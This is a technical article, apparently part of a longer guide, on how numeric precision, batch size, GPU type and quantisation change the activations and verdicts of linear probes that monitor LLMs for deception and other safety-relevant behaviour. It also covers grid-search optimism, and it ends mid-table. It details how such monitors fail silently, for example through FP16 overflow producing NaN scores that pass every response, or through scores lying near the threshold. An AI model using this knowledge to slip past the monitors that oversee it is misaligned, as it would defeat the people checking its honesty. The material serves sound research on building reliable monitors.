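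Real GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, round less often than in this example. Zhu and colleagues examined the machine instructions of the main kernels and found that these kernels mostly add in FP32 and round to 16 bits only when writing out a result. In almost every kernel, this final rounding caused far more error than the additions. However, some GPUs may also round partial sums to 16 bits, and PyTorch allows this for BF16 by default, according to its *Numerical accuracy* (2021).

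The order of additions still matters when they run in FP32, because rounding the result to BF16 can magnify a tiny difference. Suppose two orders give totals of 1.00390613 and 1.00390637, on either side of the midpoint between two BF16 values. BF16 rounds the first to 1.0 and the second to 1.0078, which makes the difference about 33,000 times larger. Two totals that are one FP32 step apart round differently in only about one in 65,536 cases. But the invented detector's language model produces 131,072 activation values per token (32 layers of 4,096), so about two of them would change, and each change affects later layers.

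Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same tokens in low precision and in FP32, the squared error grew roughly exponentially with depth. Across five models, the root-mean-square error per number in the vector computed after the last layer was between 0.036 and 0.068 in BF16, and between 0.005 and 0.009 in FP16. These figures measure each format's error against FP32, not the difference between two BF16 runs with different batch sizes, which probably share some of their rounding errors.

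### Why batch size changes the order

Each number in an activation depends on sums of thousands of products, which a GPU divides among roughly a hundred cores. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums for its share of the results. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the software often splits each sum across cores. One core might add the first 2,048 of 4,096 products while another adds the rest, and a final step combines the two totals. This changes the order in which the same products are added.

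In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He disputed the common explanation that results vary because of GPU thread timing. According to that explanation, thousands of threads run at once, and a sum depends on which finishes first. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling. Horace He multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, although the threads ran in parallel. Adding numbers in order of arrival requires an operation called an atomic add, and an LLM's forward pass (the calculation from input text to output) usually contains none.

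He then multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The row's result differed between the two cases, although repeating either case gave the same result every time. The kernel lacked batch invariance, meaning that an input's result depended on how many other inputs the GPU processed with it. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many requests arrive at the same time, so users see variation that looks random.

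To test this on a full model, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and involves no random draws, but it still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in 8. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

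This is strong evidence that batch size, not thread timing, causes the variation on a fixed machine. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this conclusion because they compare different batch sizes and hardware, not repeated runs of one set-up.

Different GPU types add further variation, because software libraries use different kernels for them. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) searched for the fastest kernel settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU and found the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Tensor cores, a GPU's special units for multiplying matrices, also add and round differently from one generation to the next. When several GPUs share a model, each computes part of some sums, so the number of GPUs also affects the order of addition.

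In the same study, text generated in BF16 with greedy decoding differed between at least two of the three GPU types on 31–100% of problems. On a single GPU type, changes in how the software batched requests altered 0–25% of the texts. GPU type probably had the larger effect, although these ranges exaggerate the difference somewhat because the first counts a disagreement between any two GPU types.

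Cooper and colleagues also traced an apparent rounding difference to the date in the prompt. Llama 3.2's standard prompt format inserts the current date, so the prompts changed when an experiment ran past midnight. Up to 37.6% of the outputs then differed between GPUs that otherwise agreed.

Batch effects can be easy to miss in an extraction run. Suppose the makers of the invented detector process their 1,000 responses in batches of 32. The last batch has only 8 responses, so it may go through different kernels from the 31 full batches. Padding also matters because the matrix has one row per token, including the filler tokens that bring every response in a batch to the same length. A batch of 32 has 1,920 rows if its longest response has 60 tokens, and 6,400 if it has 200. Grouping the responses differently can therefore change their activations even when the batch size stays the same.

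Activations saved while the model generates an answer can also differ from those saved by running the finished answer back through it. Attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, sums that information in blocks. In an example from Thinking Machines, 128 tokens fill four blocks of 32 when the model processes them together. If 80 of them are already in the model's cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, the same tokens take up five blocks, which changes the order of addition.

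### What PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees

PyTorch's deterministic mode, turned on with `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, replaces operations whose results can vary between identical calls and raises an error if it has no replacement. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), repeated calls with the same inputs in this mode give the same result on a given platform, device and PyTorch release.

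PyTorch's deterministic mode does not guarantee identical results when the batch size changes. Moving a response from a batch of 8 to a batch of 32 changes the input to the matrix multiplication, and the mode allows a different order of addition for each input. According to the PyTorch documentation, the first result of a batched multiplication also may not be bitwise identical to the result of the same multiplication done alone.

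Deterministic mode makes little difference during extraction, because PyTorch's four attention implementations are already deterministic in the forward pass. The variation arises in the backward pass, which only training uses. But the four implementations add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ, and PyTorch selects among them automatically. A team that wants identical activations has to use the same implementation each time, as well as the same batches.

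### How rounding changes generated text

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on text generated with greedy decoding. They ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

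| Model | BF16: AIME'24 | BF16: MATH500 | FP16: AIME'24 | FP16: MATH500 | FP32: AIME'24 | FP32: MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

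The 9.15 looks large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On A100 GPUs, that model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16, depending on the configuration, and always 13 in FP32. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the spread in BF16 was only about one point. Results usually, but not always, varied less in FP16 than in BF16.

Accuracy can stay stable even when the generated text changes a lot. For the first model, the BF16 text differed between configurations on 99.6% of the MATH500 problems, and the first difference came after about 65 tokens on average. In FP32, the text differed on 5.8% of the problems according to the paper's detailed table, or 2.2% according to its main text, and the first difference came after about 1,800 tokens on average.

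Generated text can change when the two most probable next tokens are almost tied. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% under another. The model then continued from a different word, and the two texts diverged.

The size of this change is consistent with a single BF16 step. A model converts raw scores (logits) into probabilities, and a gap of g between two logits makes one token e^g times as probable as the other. The ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 is e^0.125. Neighbouring BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the two logits were probably in that range, one step apart in the first configuration and equal in the second. Cooper and colleagues found the same median gap of 0.125 at the first differing token when they compared BF16 texts between GPU types.

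They also estimated how often such ties arise. For small gaps, the share of tokens whose top two logits lie within x of each other was roughly 0.06x to 0.17x. Changing the GPU type shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16. If a middle value of 0.1x holds and every gap shifts by that amount, then

p = ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.3%

is the chance that a given token changes. The factor of one half is there because only shifts in one direction bring the second token to the top. The chance that a text of L tokens changes somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L, or about 15% for a 50-token answer and 96% for a 1,000-token answer. Predictions of this kind by Cooper and colleagues were typically about 1.5 times the measured rate. The formula also shows why more precision never reduces the risk to zero: making the shifts ten times smaller makes changes ten times rarer, but there is no size below which they stop.

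Sampling with a fixed seed has the same weakness. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per AIME'24 problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six configurations. The average accuracy in FP32 was 11.46% every time, but in BF16 it ranged from 9.38% to 11.25%. A probing team that generates its own responses in BF16 can therefore get a different dataset after changing only the batch size. Saving and reusing the responses prevents this, although the activations can still vary to a smaller degree.

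### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies make the rounding errors too small to matter in most cases, and others fix the order of addition.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FP32 | Nearly all text changes from batch size, GPU type and GPU count | Differences in the last FP32 digits | Twice the memory of BF16, and much slower |
| LayerCast | The same | The same | A third less memory than full FP32, but no faster arithmetic |
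| ReproFuse | Differences in the linear layers between three GPU types and between small batches | Differences from attention; no tests with several GPUs | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast |
| HEAL | Nearly all answer changes between GPU types | Small differences in activations | 1.7 to 2.2 times the BF16 time per token |
| Batch-invariant kernels | All differences from batch size on one GPU type | Differences between GPU types, and the BF16 rounding error itself | 1.6 to 2.1 times the default running time |

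Estimates of how much FP32 slows a model vary widely. Yuan and colleagues say it doubles the running time. Zhu and colleagues measured slowdowns of 4.2 to 13.1 times per generated token across different GPUs and models. True FP32 arithmetic is slower because it cannot use the fast 16-bit tensor cores.

A run labelled "FP32" may also use less precision than FP32. Recent NVIDIA GPUs offer a faster mode called TF32, which reads only 10 fraction bits of each input. PyTorch turns it off for matrix multiplication by default, but Zhu and colleagues found it on in some attention kernels of vLLM, a popular program for running LLMs. Cooper and colleagues point out that PyTorch's switch does not affect kernels written in the Triton language. In TF32, 2.0–3.8% of answers differed from an FP32 reference, compared with at most 0.01% in true FP32 and 8.0–16.5% in BF16.

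Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. All the arithmetic runs in FP32, so the generated text rarely changes. But the GPU's standard library still determines the order of addition. When Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on the A100 and H100, the last digits of a row's result changed at every batch size above one.

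The paper's own method, ReproFuse, uses the same formats but also fixes the order of addition and avoids tensor cores. In the paper's tests, the linear layers (the multiplications by the model's weight matrices) gave identical bits on all three GPU types. The attention kernels could still vary, and this changed one token in one answer. The batch tests covered at most 64 rows. That is enough for generating text, where each response adds one row per step, but two 50-token responses make 100 rows when the model reads them whole. The tests therefore don't establish batch invariance for most extraction runs.

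HEAL, a method by Zhu and colleagues, uses fast 16-bit hardware but recovers the digits that rounding would lose. It splits each input to a matrix multiplication into two FP16 numbers. For example, 1.0043 becomes 1.00390625 plus a remainder of 0.00039375, which HEAL multiplies by 1,024 and stores as about 0.4032. It multiplies both parts by the weights, scales the second result back down, and adds the two. For attention, HEAL stores values as 16-bit integers, whose even spacing suits them better than FP16. With HEAL, only 0.06–0.10% of answers differed from the FP32 reference. The method is designed to keep answers stable, so it does not guarantee identical activations.

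Batch-invariant kernels keep BF16 and add numbers in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines uses one kernel configuration for all shapes, which reduces speed by about 20%. For attention, standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, then use a different number of parts when the workload changes. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of 256, so the same tokens give three full parts and one of 232 whatever else is in the batch. In a test with 1,000 requests, the running time rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved attention kernel.

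A probing experiment on saved responses can often use plain FP32. The invented detector's 1,000 responses contain about 50,000 tokens. A language model with the detector's dimensions has roughly 8 billion weights and needs about two operations per weight for each token, or 8 × 10¹⁴ in total. An A100 can perform about 19.5 trillion FP32 operations a second, so extraction would take at least 41 seconds, and probably a few minutes in practice. For a model with 70 billion weights, the FP32 weights alone take 280 GB, so 16-bit storage with FP32 arithmetic is more practical.

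A team that must use BF16 can process each response separately, without padding. The order of addition then doesn't depend on other responses, so the activations should be identical in every run on the same GPU type and software. Extraction is slower this way, and the activations can still differ on another GPU type.

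## Whether numeric precision changes a probe's verdicts

When the batch size changes, BF16 rounding slightly alters almost every activation, but a detector's verdict flips only if its score crosses the threshold. This is rare for a fixed text. Flips are much more common when rounding changes the text that the model generates. In FP16, at least one popular model produces no valid activations beyond its early layers.

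### How far a score has to move

If rounding changes an activation from x to x + d, a linear probe's score, w·x + b, shifts by w·d. The verdict flips only if the shift is towards the threshold and |w·d| is greater than the score's original distance from it.

An activation with score s lies |s − t| / ‖w‖ from the decision boundary, where t is the threshold and w is the probe's weight vector. If rounding changes the activation by a vector d, it can move the activation towards the boundary by at most ‖d‖. For example, if the activation has length 100 and rounding changes it by 1%, ‖d‖ is 1, so the verdict can't change if the activation is more than 1 away from the boundary.

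Even a shift of 1 would require d to point straight along w. If d points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, its component along w has a standard deviation of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Only activations within about 0.03 of the boundary are then at much risk. The expected share of flips is approximately

flip rate ≈ 0.8 × τ × f

where τ is the standard deviation of the shift and f is the density of activations at the boundary, meaning the share of them per unit of distance. Suppose the activations in each class vary equally in all directions, with a standard deviation of 100/64, or 1.56, along w. If the scores follow two bell curves with an AUROC of 0.96 and the threshold lies midway between them, f is about 0.12 and the flip rate is 0.15%. Among the invented detector's 200 test responses, that is 0.3 of a flip.

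A rounding error is roughly proportional to the number it affects, so real rounding noise is largest where the activations are largest, rather than random in direction. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ranked the 50 directions in which activations vary most, once by the variance of the data and once by the variance of the noise. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.88. In a direction with ten times the typical spread, the noise could also be ten times larger, 0.16 instead of 0.016.

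Making all activations ten times larger also makes their BF16 rounding errors about ten times larger. This alone does not raise the flip rate, because the activations also spread ten times more widely and fewer of them lie close to the probe's decision boundary. The rate rises when an activation value is large for reasons unrelated to the property the probe detects. LLM activations contain a few very large values. If one of them always lies near 100, where BF16 values are 0.5 apart, a difference of 0.2 between honest and deceptive answers is smaller than one rounding step.

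### An experiment with 768 probes

Khatri measured how often probe verdicts flip on three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B). Each model ran in FP32, BF16 and FP16, at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. It read film reviews and text messages and continued each one by 20 tokens with greedy decoding. The probes classified the reviews as positive or negative and the messages as spam or ordinary.

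Khatri saved activations at four depths (layer 3, the layers halfway and three quarters of the way through the model, and the last layer) and at four token positions (the last prompt token and generated tokens 5, 10 and 20). For each combination of model, dataset, format, depth and position, Khatri trained a logistic regression and two MLP probes on activations from batch size 4. This gave 768 probes, excluding Gemma in FP16. Khatri then tested each probe, without retraining it, on the same texts under the other configurations.

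Khatri retrained all the probes on the saved activations and got exactly the same scores, so any difference in scores comes from extracting the activations and not from training the probes. Khatri also padded every text to 128 tokens, which removes the variation in batch shape that texts of different lengths would cause.

At the last prompt token, accuracy did not change in 74% of 1,392 comparisons, and it never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, or 5 of the 1,066 reviews in the test set. Khatri also compared individual verdicts from the final-layer probes trained in FP32 and found that about one in 1,300 (0.076%) flipped.

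| What differs between the runs | Median change in prompt activations | Verdicts flipped at the prompt | Texts on different tokens at token 20 | Verdicts flipped at token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in FP32 | at most 0.00005% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Batch size, in FP16 | 0.13–0.17% | 0.018% | 3.6% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in BF16 | 0.49–1.3% | 0.143% | 25.1% | 3.63% |
| FP32 against FP16 | 0.11–0.16% | 0.012% | 4.7% | 0.72% |
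| FP32 against BF16 | 0.44–1.0% | 0.117% | 31.7% | 4.37% |

These numbers fit the margin argument. FP16's steps are eight times finer than BF16's. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, FP16 also had about an eighth of the batch-size noise and flipped about an eighth as many verdicts at the prompt. The BF16 flip rate of 0.143% is close to the 0.15% in the worked example, but this is partly luck because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions.

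Changing the batch size within BF16 moved Gemma's activations by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% from switching between FP32 and BF16. Training and running a probe in BF16 therefore doesn't avoid rounding differences if the batch size changes. If the rounding errors in two BF16 runs were independent, the runs would differ by about √2 × 0.44%, or 0.62%. The smaller measured difference suggests that they share some of their errors.

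The relative noise in deeper layers was typically only 1.6 times that in layer 3. Khatri divides the error by the length of the activation, so if activations also grow with depth, this result is compatible with the exponential growth in error that Zhu and colleagues found.

In FP32, changing only the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. That count overstates the evidence because it comes from only 1,870 texts, each tested with three models, three pairs of batch sizes, three probe types and four token positions. For Llama and Qwen, nearly all the prompt activations were identical to the last bit across batch sizes, so the verdicts based on them could hardly have differed. The result still supports using FP32 for audits, at least on this hardware and at these batch sizes.

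### Noise in the activation or a change in the text

Flips became far more common at the generated tokens. Khatri separated the texts whose generated tokens matched at every saved position from those that differed at one or more:

| Token the probe reads | All texts | Matching tokens | Different tokens | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
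| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At token 20, the texts with different tokens made up about a fifth of the total but accounted for about 96% of the flips. Khatri concludes that the probe is robust but its input is not. If noise only slightly changes the numbers the model computes from the same text, the verdict rarely changes. But once noise has changed a generated token, the probe is reading a different text.

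The model's choice of next token is much less stable than the probe's verdict. At the last prompt token, changing the batch size in BF16 changed 0.14% of verdicts but 2.1% of next tokens. A probe has two possible classes, which are usually well separated, while the model has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often nearly tied.

Once the text had changed, the cause of the change made little difference. Between 12.5% and 15.8% of verdicts flipped among such texts at token 20, whichever format or batch size had caused the divergence. The overall flip rate can therefore be estimated from how often texts diverge. For a batch-size change in BF16, 25.8% of texts differed at one of the saved positions, which gives

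0.258 × 13.2% + 0.742 × 0.28% ≈ 3.6%

and this matches the measured rate.

Verdicts flipped about twice as often at the generated tokens as at the prompt, even when the tokens matched. The probes were less accurate at later tokens, so more scores probably lay near the threshold. Some texts may also have diverged and then matched again between the saved positions.

The way the experiment assigned labels limits how far these rates apply to a deception detector. The correct label belonged to the prompt and stayed the same when the continuation changed, so every flip meant that one of the two verdicts was wrong. With a deception detector, a different answer may deserve a different verdict, so a flip between two generated answers can be correct. Only flips on identical text are clearly detector errors.

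The texts may also have diverged unusually often. A quarter of the BF16 texts differed by token 20, which implies about a 1.5% chance of diverging at each token, five times the 0.3% estimated in the previous section for a change of GPU type. Khatri gave the models raw text with no question to answer. A film review can continue in many ways, so near-ties between candidate tokens were probably more common than in answers to questions.

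### Why accuracy hides flips

Accuracy depends on how many verdicts are correct, not on which ones. If a new batch size turns i correct verdicts wrong and j wrong verdicts correct among n examples, then

change in accuracy = (j − i) / n

flip rate = (j + i) / n

Khatri's verdict flips were almost evenly balanced, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other at token 20. The flip rate was about twice the average change in accuracy at the prompt and nine times that change at token 20.

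These factors grow with the size of the test set. If each flip is equally likely to correct a verdict or spoil it, k flips change the number of correct verdicts by about 0.8√k on average. Khatri's test sets held 935 texts on average, so a flip rate of 2.76% means about 26 flips and a net change of about 4 texts, or 0.4 points. The measured average was 0.31 points. With 100,000 examples, the same flip rate would mean 2,760 flips but a net change of only about 42, so accuracy, though measured more precisely, would understate the flips by a factor of about 65.

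Quantising a model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits, can similarly change its answers without changing its accuracy. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) describes quantised models that lose correct answers on some prompts and gain them on others. As compression increased, agreement on individual examples fell before accuracy did.

### When FP16 overflows

Khatri excluded Gemma-3-4B in FP16 because most of its output was invalid. Every activation saved at the three deeper layers was NaN ("not a number", an undefined result), as was every output score. This happened across all datasets, batch sizes and token positions.

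Gemma's activations exceed the range of FP16. Khatri cites reports from users who attribute this to the way the model scales its token embeddings, combined with large weights after its normalisation steps. An activation that overflows becomes infinite, and normalisation then divides it by a measure of its own size, which is also infinite, producing NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so NaNs spread through the later layers.

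Unlike rounding, overflow depends on a format's range rather than the size of its steps, so Gemma works in BF16 despite the coarser rounding. The margin argument doesn't apply to a NaN score, which has no distance from the threshold. Zhu and colleagues saw no values near the limit in their tests, so the risk seems to depend heavily on the model.

A detector can fail silently when activations are NaN. Under standard floating-point rules, "score > threshold" is false when the score is NaN, so a simple detector would pass every response as honest. Replacing NaN with zero also hides the problem, because every response then has the same activation and score. Checking only an early layer isn't enough. Gemma's activations at layer 3 were finite, but they were meaningless at the generated tokens because the model had chosen those tokens from NaN output scores.

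### What this implies at 1% false positives

Khatri's results come from favourable conditions. The probes were 91–99% accurate on spam and 74–87% on film reviews, and neither task involves deception or an opponent trying to evade detection. Production servers often use batches larger than 16 and constantly vary the batch size, which may trigger different GPU kernels. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe with only one seed, so the 0.47-point change can't be compared with the variation between seeds.

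The two larger models did not fit on the main GPU in FP32, so Khatri used a different type of GPU for those runs. For these models, comparisons between FP32 and the 16-bit formats therefore mix the effects of format and GPU. The comparisons on a single GPU support the same conclusions, but they can't measure the GPU's effect.

Limiting false positives to 1% requires a higher threshold than maximizing accuracy does. In the earlier example with two bell curves and an AUROC of 0.96, this threshold falls near the middle of the deceptive scores, where they are most crowded, and the detector would catch about 56% of deceptive responses. With the same noise as before, the flip rate rises from 0.15% to about 0.31% for deceptive responses and falls to about 0.02% for honest ones. Half of the honest flips remove a false alarm and half add one, so about one false alarm in a hundred would be replaced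 by another.

That effect is still small, and it agrees with Khatri's own measurement, in which the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate moved by at most 0.34 points. This figure appears to be an average over many pairs of runs. Individual pairs may have moved more, because gains and losses can cancel in an average.

The effect could be larger for a detector with many scores close to its threshold. For the *AgentDecept* probe described in the first section, 38% of deceptive runs scored between the thresholds for 1% and 2% false positives. If those thresholds are close together, a little noise could flip many verdicts. AUROC and recall do not measure the distance between thresholds, so the team running the detector has to compare the scores with the noise directly. Khatri also expects safety probes to be more sensitive than the ones in the experiment because safety probes have smaller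 margins.

### Other hardware and quantised weights

Rounding noise can be much larger than in Khatri's experiment. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that marks when a model gives up a correct answer under pressure from the user. Before the main experiment, they checked the numerical accuracy of their Apple hardware by running one prompt and comparing the last token's activation at each layer with an FP32 calculation on a CPU.

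The lowest cosine similarity at any layer was 1.000000 in FP32 and 0.9757 in BF16. The BF16 figure corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, or a change of about 22% in the activation if the error is at right angles to it. In Khatri, the typical change between FP32 and BF16 was at most 1%, which would give a cosine of about 0.99995. With an error of 22%, the flip rate in the worked example would rise from 0.15% to about 3%.

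The two measurements are not directly comparable because Aamir and Bin Adil report the worst layer for a single prompt, while Khatri reports medians over thousands of texts. Aamir and Bin Adil also used smaller models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and different software and hardware. They didn't test whether BF16 changed any verdicts. Using FP32 throughout was sensible because it takes little memory at this size, but a result from a single prompt can't show that BF16 is generally unsafe on Apple hardware.

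Quantisation is a larger change than a new batch size because it alters the weights, typically reducing them from 16 bits each to 8 or 4. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) ran the same 1,000 questions and answers through Llama-3-8B in FP16 and in NF4, a 4-bit format. The mean cosine similarity between the final-layer activations was 0.98, similar to that of the worst layer in the Apple test. Probes for correct answers had AUROCs of 0.74 in FP16 and 0.72 in NF4, a difference well within the error bars. Chauhan trained a separate probe for each format, so the result shows that the information survives quantisation but doesn't show whether a probe trained on FP16 activations would still work on NF4 ones.

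Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested existing probes. Duan trained them on two models in BF16, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and prompts that a model should refuse. The probes then stayed fixed while the models changed:

| Change to the model | Probes tested | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
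|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices (LoRA) | 1,440 | about −0.04 | 43% | 13.75% |
| The same, on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 13.75% |

The 840 quantised tests are not independent, because they reuse the same four test sets across six layers and five seeds, but the contrast with fine-tuning is still too large to be explained by sampling error. Fine-tuning mostly moved the signal rather than destroying it, since retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

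Small models may be more sensitive to quantisation. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested probes that separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones that look similar. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probes lost 2.3 AUROC points with 8-bit weights and 3.6 with 4-bit weights, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 points on the 7B version. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples reduced the loss on the smaller model to at most 0.4 points.

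*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how strongly activations separate concepts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that quantisation changed this measure by at most 4.4%. For harmful content, the separation fell from 5.67 standard deviations in FP16 to 5.42 with 4-bit weights.

These studies measure AUROC or separation, not how often verdicts flip, and a stable AUROC doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. If quantisation shifts all the scores by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a fixed threshold gives a different false-positive rate. Teams that plan to run a quantised model can avoid most of the mismatch by training the probe and setting the threshold on that model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* takes this approach with three 4-bit models.

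### Re-encoding stored text

A team can remove the largest source of flipped verdicts in an experiment by saving each response once and re-encoding it, which means running the saved text back through the model to extract its activations. The only remaining source is noise in the activations, which flipped about 0.3% of verdicts or fewer in Khatri's experiment.

Researchers should store token IDs as well as text. A model can generate a word using different tokens from those its tokeniser would choose, so retokenising the text may change the input. The stored sequence should include the prompt and all formatting tokens. Researchers should also report the number format, batch size, padding, GPU type, attention implementation and any weight quantisation used during extraction.

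Researchers should also report whether the model used its key-value cache, since the cache changes the order of addition, as *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) notes. A probe trained on re-encoded responses may therefore read slightly different activations during live generation. Extracting activations for a sample of responses with and without the cache shows whether this changes any verdicts.

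Re-encoding does not make a live system generate the same answer twice. It also requires an extra pass through the model, which cancels much of the computation a probe saves. For live monitors, Khatri instead suggests batch-invariant generation or measuring the flip rate under real operating conditions.

The extraction program should check every saved activation and model output score for NaN and infinity. If it finds any, it should stop instead of replacing them or dropping the affected responses. Switching from FP16 to BF16 or FP32 usually fixes an overflow, but the team then has to extract all the activations again so that the whole dataset uses one format.

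Measuring the flip rate requires two extraction runs on the same stored tokens, for example at batch sizes of 1 and 32, with the probe and threshold unchanged. If the detector will run on newly generated text, a second comparison should regenerate the responses in each configuration. The two flip rates should stay separate, because the first measures the effect of rounding on the probe and the second also includes changes in the text.

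A small test set can't measure a very low flip rate. If none of the invented detector's 200 verdicts flips, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The scores are more informative than the verdicts. If the largest shift between two runs is 0.02 and the closest score is 0.3 from the threshold, rounding is unlikely to flip the verdicts on similar responses. But if several scores are within 0.02 of the threshold, their verdicts could change with the next batch size, even if none changed in this test.

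## How grid search on a validation set inflates a score

The highest of the invented detector's 480 validation scores is partly due to luck. Some configurations happen to suit the 200 validation responses better than they would suit new ones, and the search is more likely to pick them. Fixed seeds and FP32 activations make the score repeatable, but they don't make it a more accurate estimate of how the detector would perform on new responses.

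### What belongs to the search space

The search space is the set of all configurations that could have become the published detector. Papers often list only the values of C or λ, but the layer, token position, pooling rule, probe type and standardisation (rescaling each number in the activation to mean zero and variance one) can matter just as much. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained hallucination probes on a range of open models. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (in their data, agreeing with a user's false claim). The table combines some of their results with one from Cho and colleagues.

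| Choice | Settings compared | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Random layer / best layer | 0.918 / 0.952 | Lee and colleagues |
| Regularisation | C = 1 / C = 0.001 | 0.935 / 0.957 | Lee and colleagues |
| Pooling, for sycophancy | Last token / average | 0.976 / 0.928 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Pooling, for high stakes | Last token / average | 0.885 / 0.962 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Probe type, for high stakes | Mass-mean / logistic regression | 0.962 / 0.993 | Bajwa and Poesio |
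| Standardisation, on GPT-2 | Off / on | 0.47 / 0.72 | Cho and colleagues |

Both pooling rows use a mass-mean probe, but the better pooling rule differs between them. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the difference to the data, in which sycophantic and candid replies differ mainly in the last word, while the evidence of high stakes is spread over the whole text. The GPT-2 result is an extreme case. On the four other models that Cho and colleagues tested with and without standardisation, it changed the AUROC by at most 0.017.

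Seeds, prompt wordings and decision thresholds are also part of the search if the experimenter tried several and kept the best, as Kramár and colleagues did with 100 seeds. Informal attempts count too. If a researcher gets a weak result from the last token and a better one after switching to the average over tokens, they have searched over two pooling rules, even if they report only the second. Copying a setting from earlier work doesn't add to the search unless the earlier team tuned it on the same data.

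### Why the winner's score is too high

Let μₖ be the score that configuration k would get on unlimited new data from the same source. Its validation score is

Vₖ = μₖ + εₖ

where the error εₖ comes from the limited number of validation examples and averages zero. The score of any configuration fixed in advance is therefore right on average. A grid search instead reports the highest of K scores. That maximum is never below the validation score of the truly best configuration, so on average it is at least as high as the best μₖ. The winner's own μ can't exceed the best μₖ. The winner's validation score is therefore too high on average, except in the special case where luck never affects the choice. Selection optimism is the average difference between the winner's validation score and its μ.

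A short calculation limits its size. Suppose each error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[max ε]) ≤ E[e^(t·max ε)] ≤ Σ E[e^(t·εₖ)] = K·e^(t²σ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of K positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

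E[max ε] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, which gives

selection optimism ≤ σ√(2 ln K)

This limit applies even if the errors are correlated or the configurations differ in quality.

For the invented detector, take accuracy as the score and suppose every configuration has a true accuracy of 0.80. With 200 validation examples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the errors are also independent, the expected optimism is σ times the average maximum of K standard Gaussian numbers:

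| Configurations | Average maximum | Expected optimism | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
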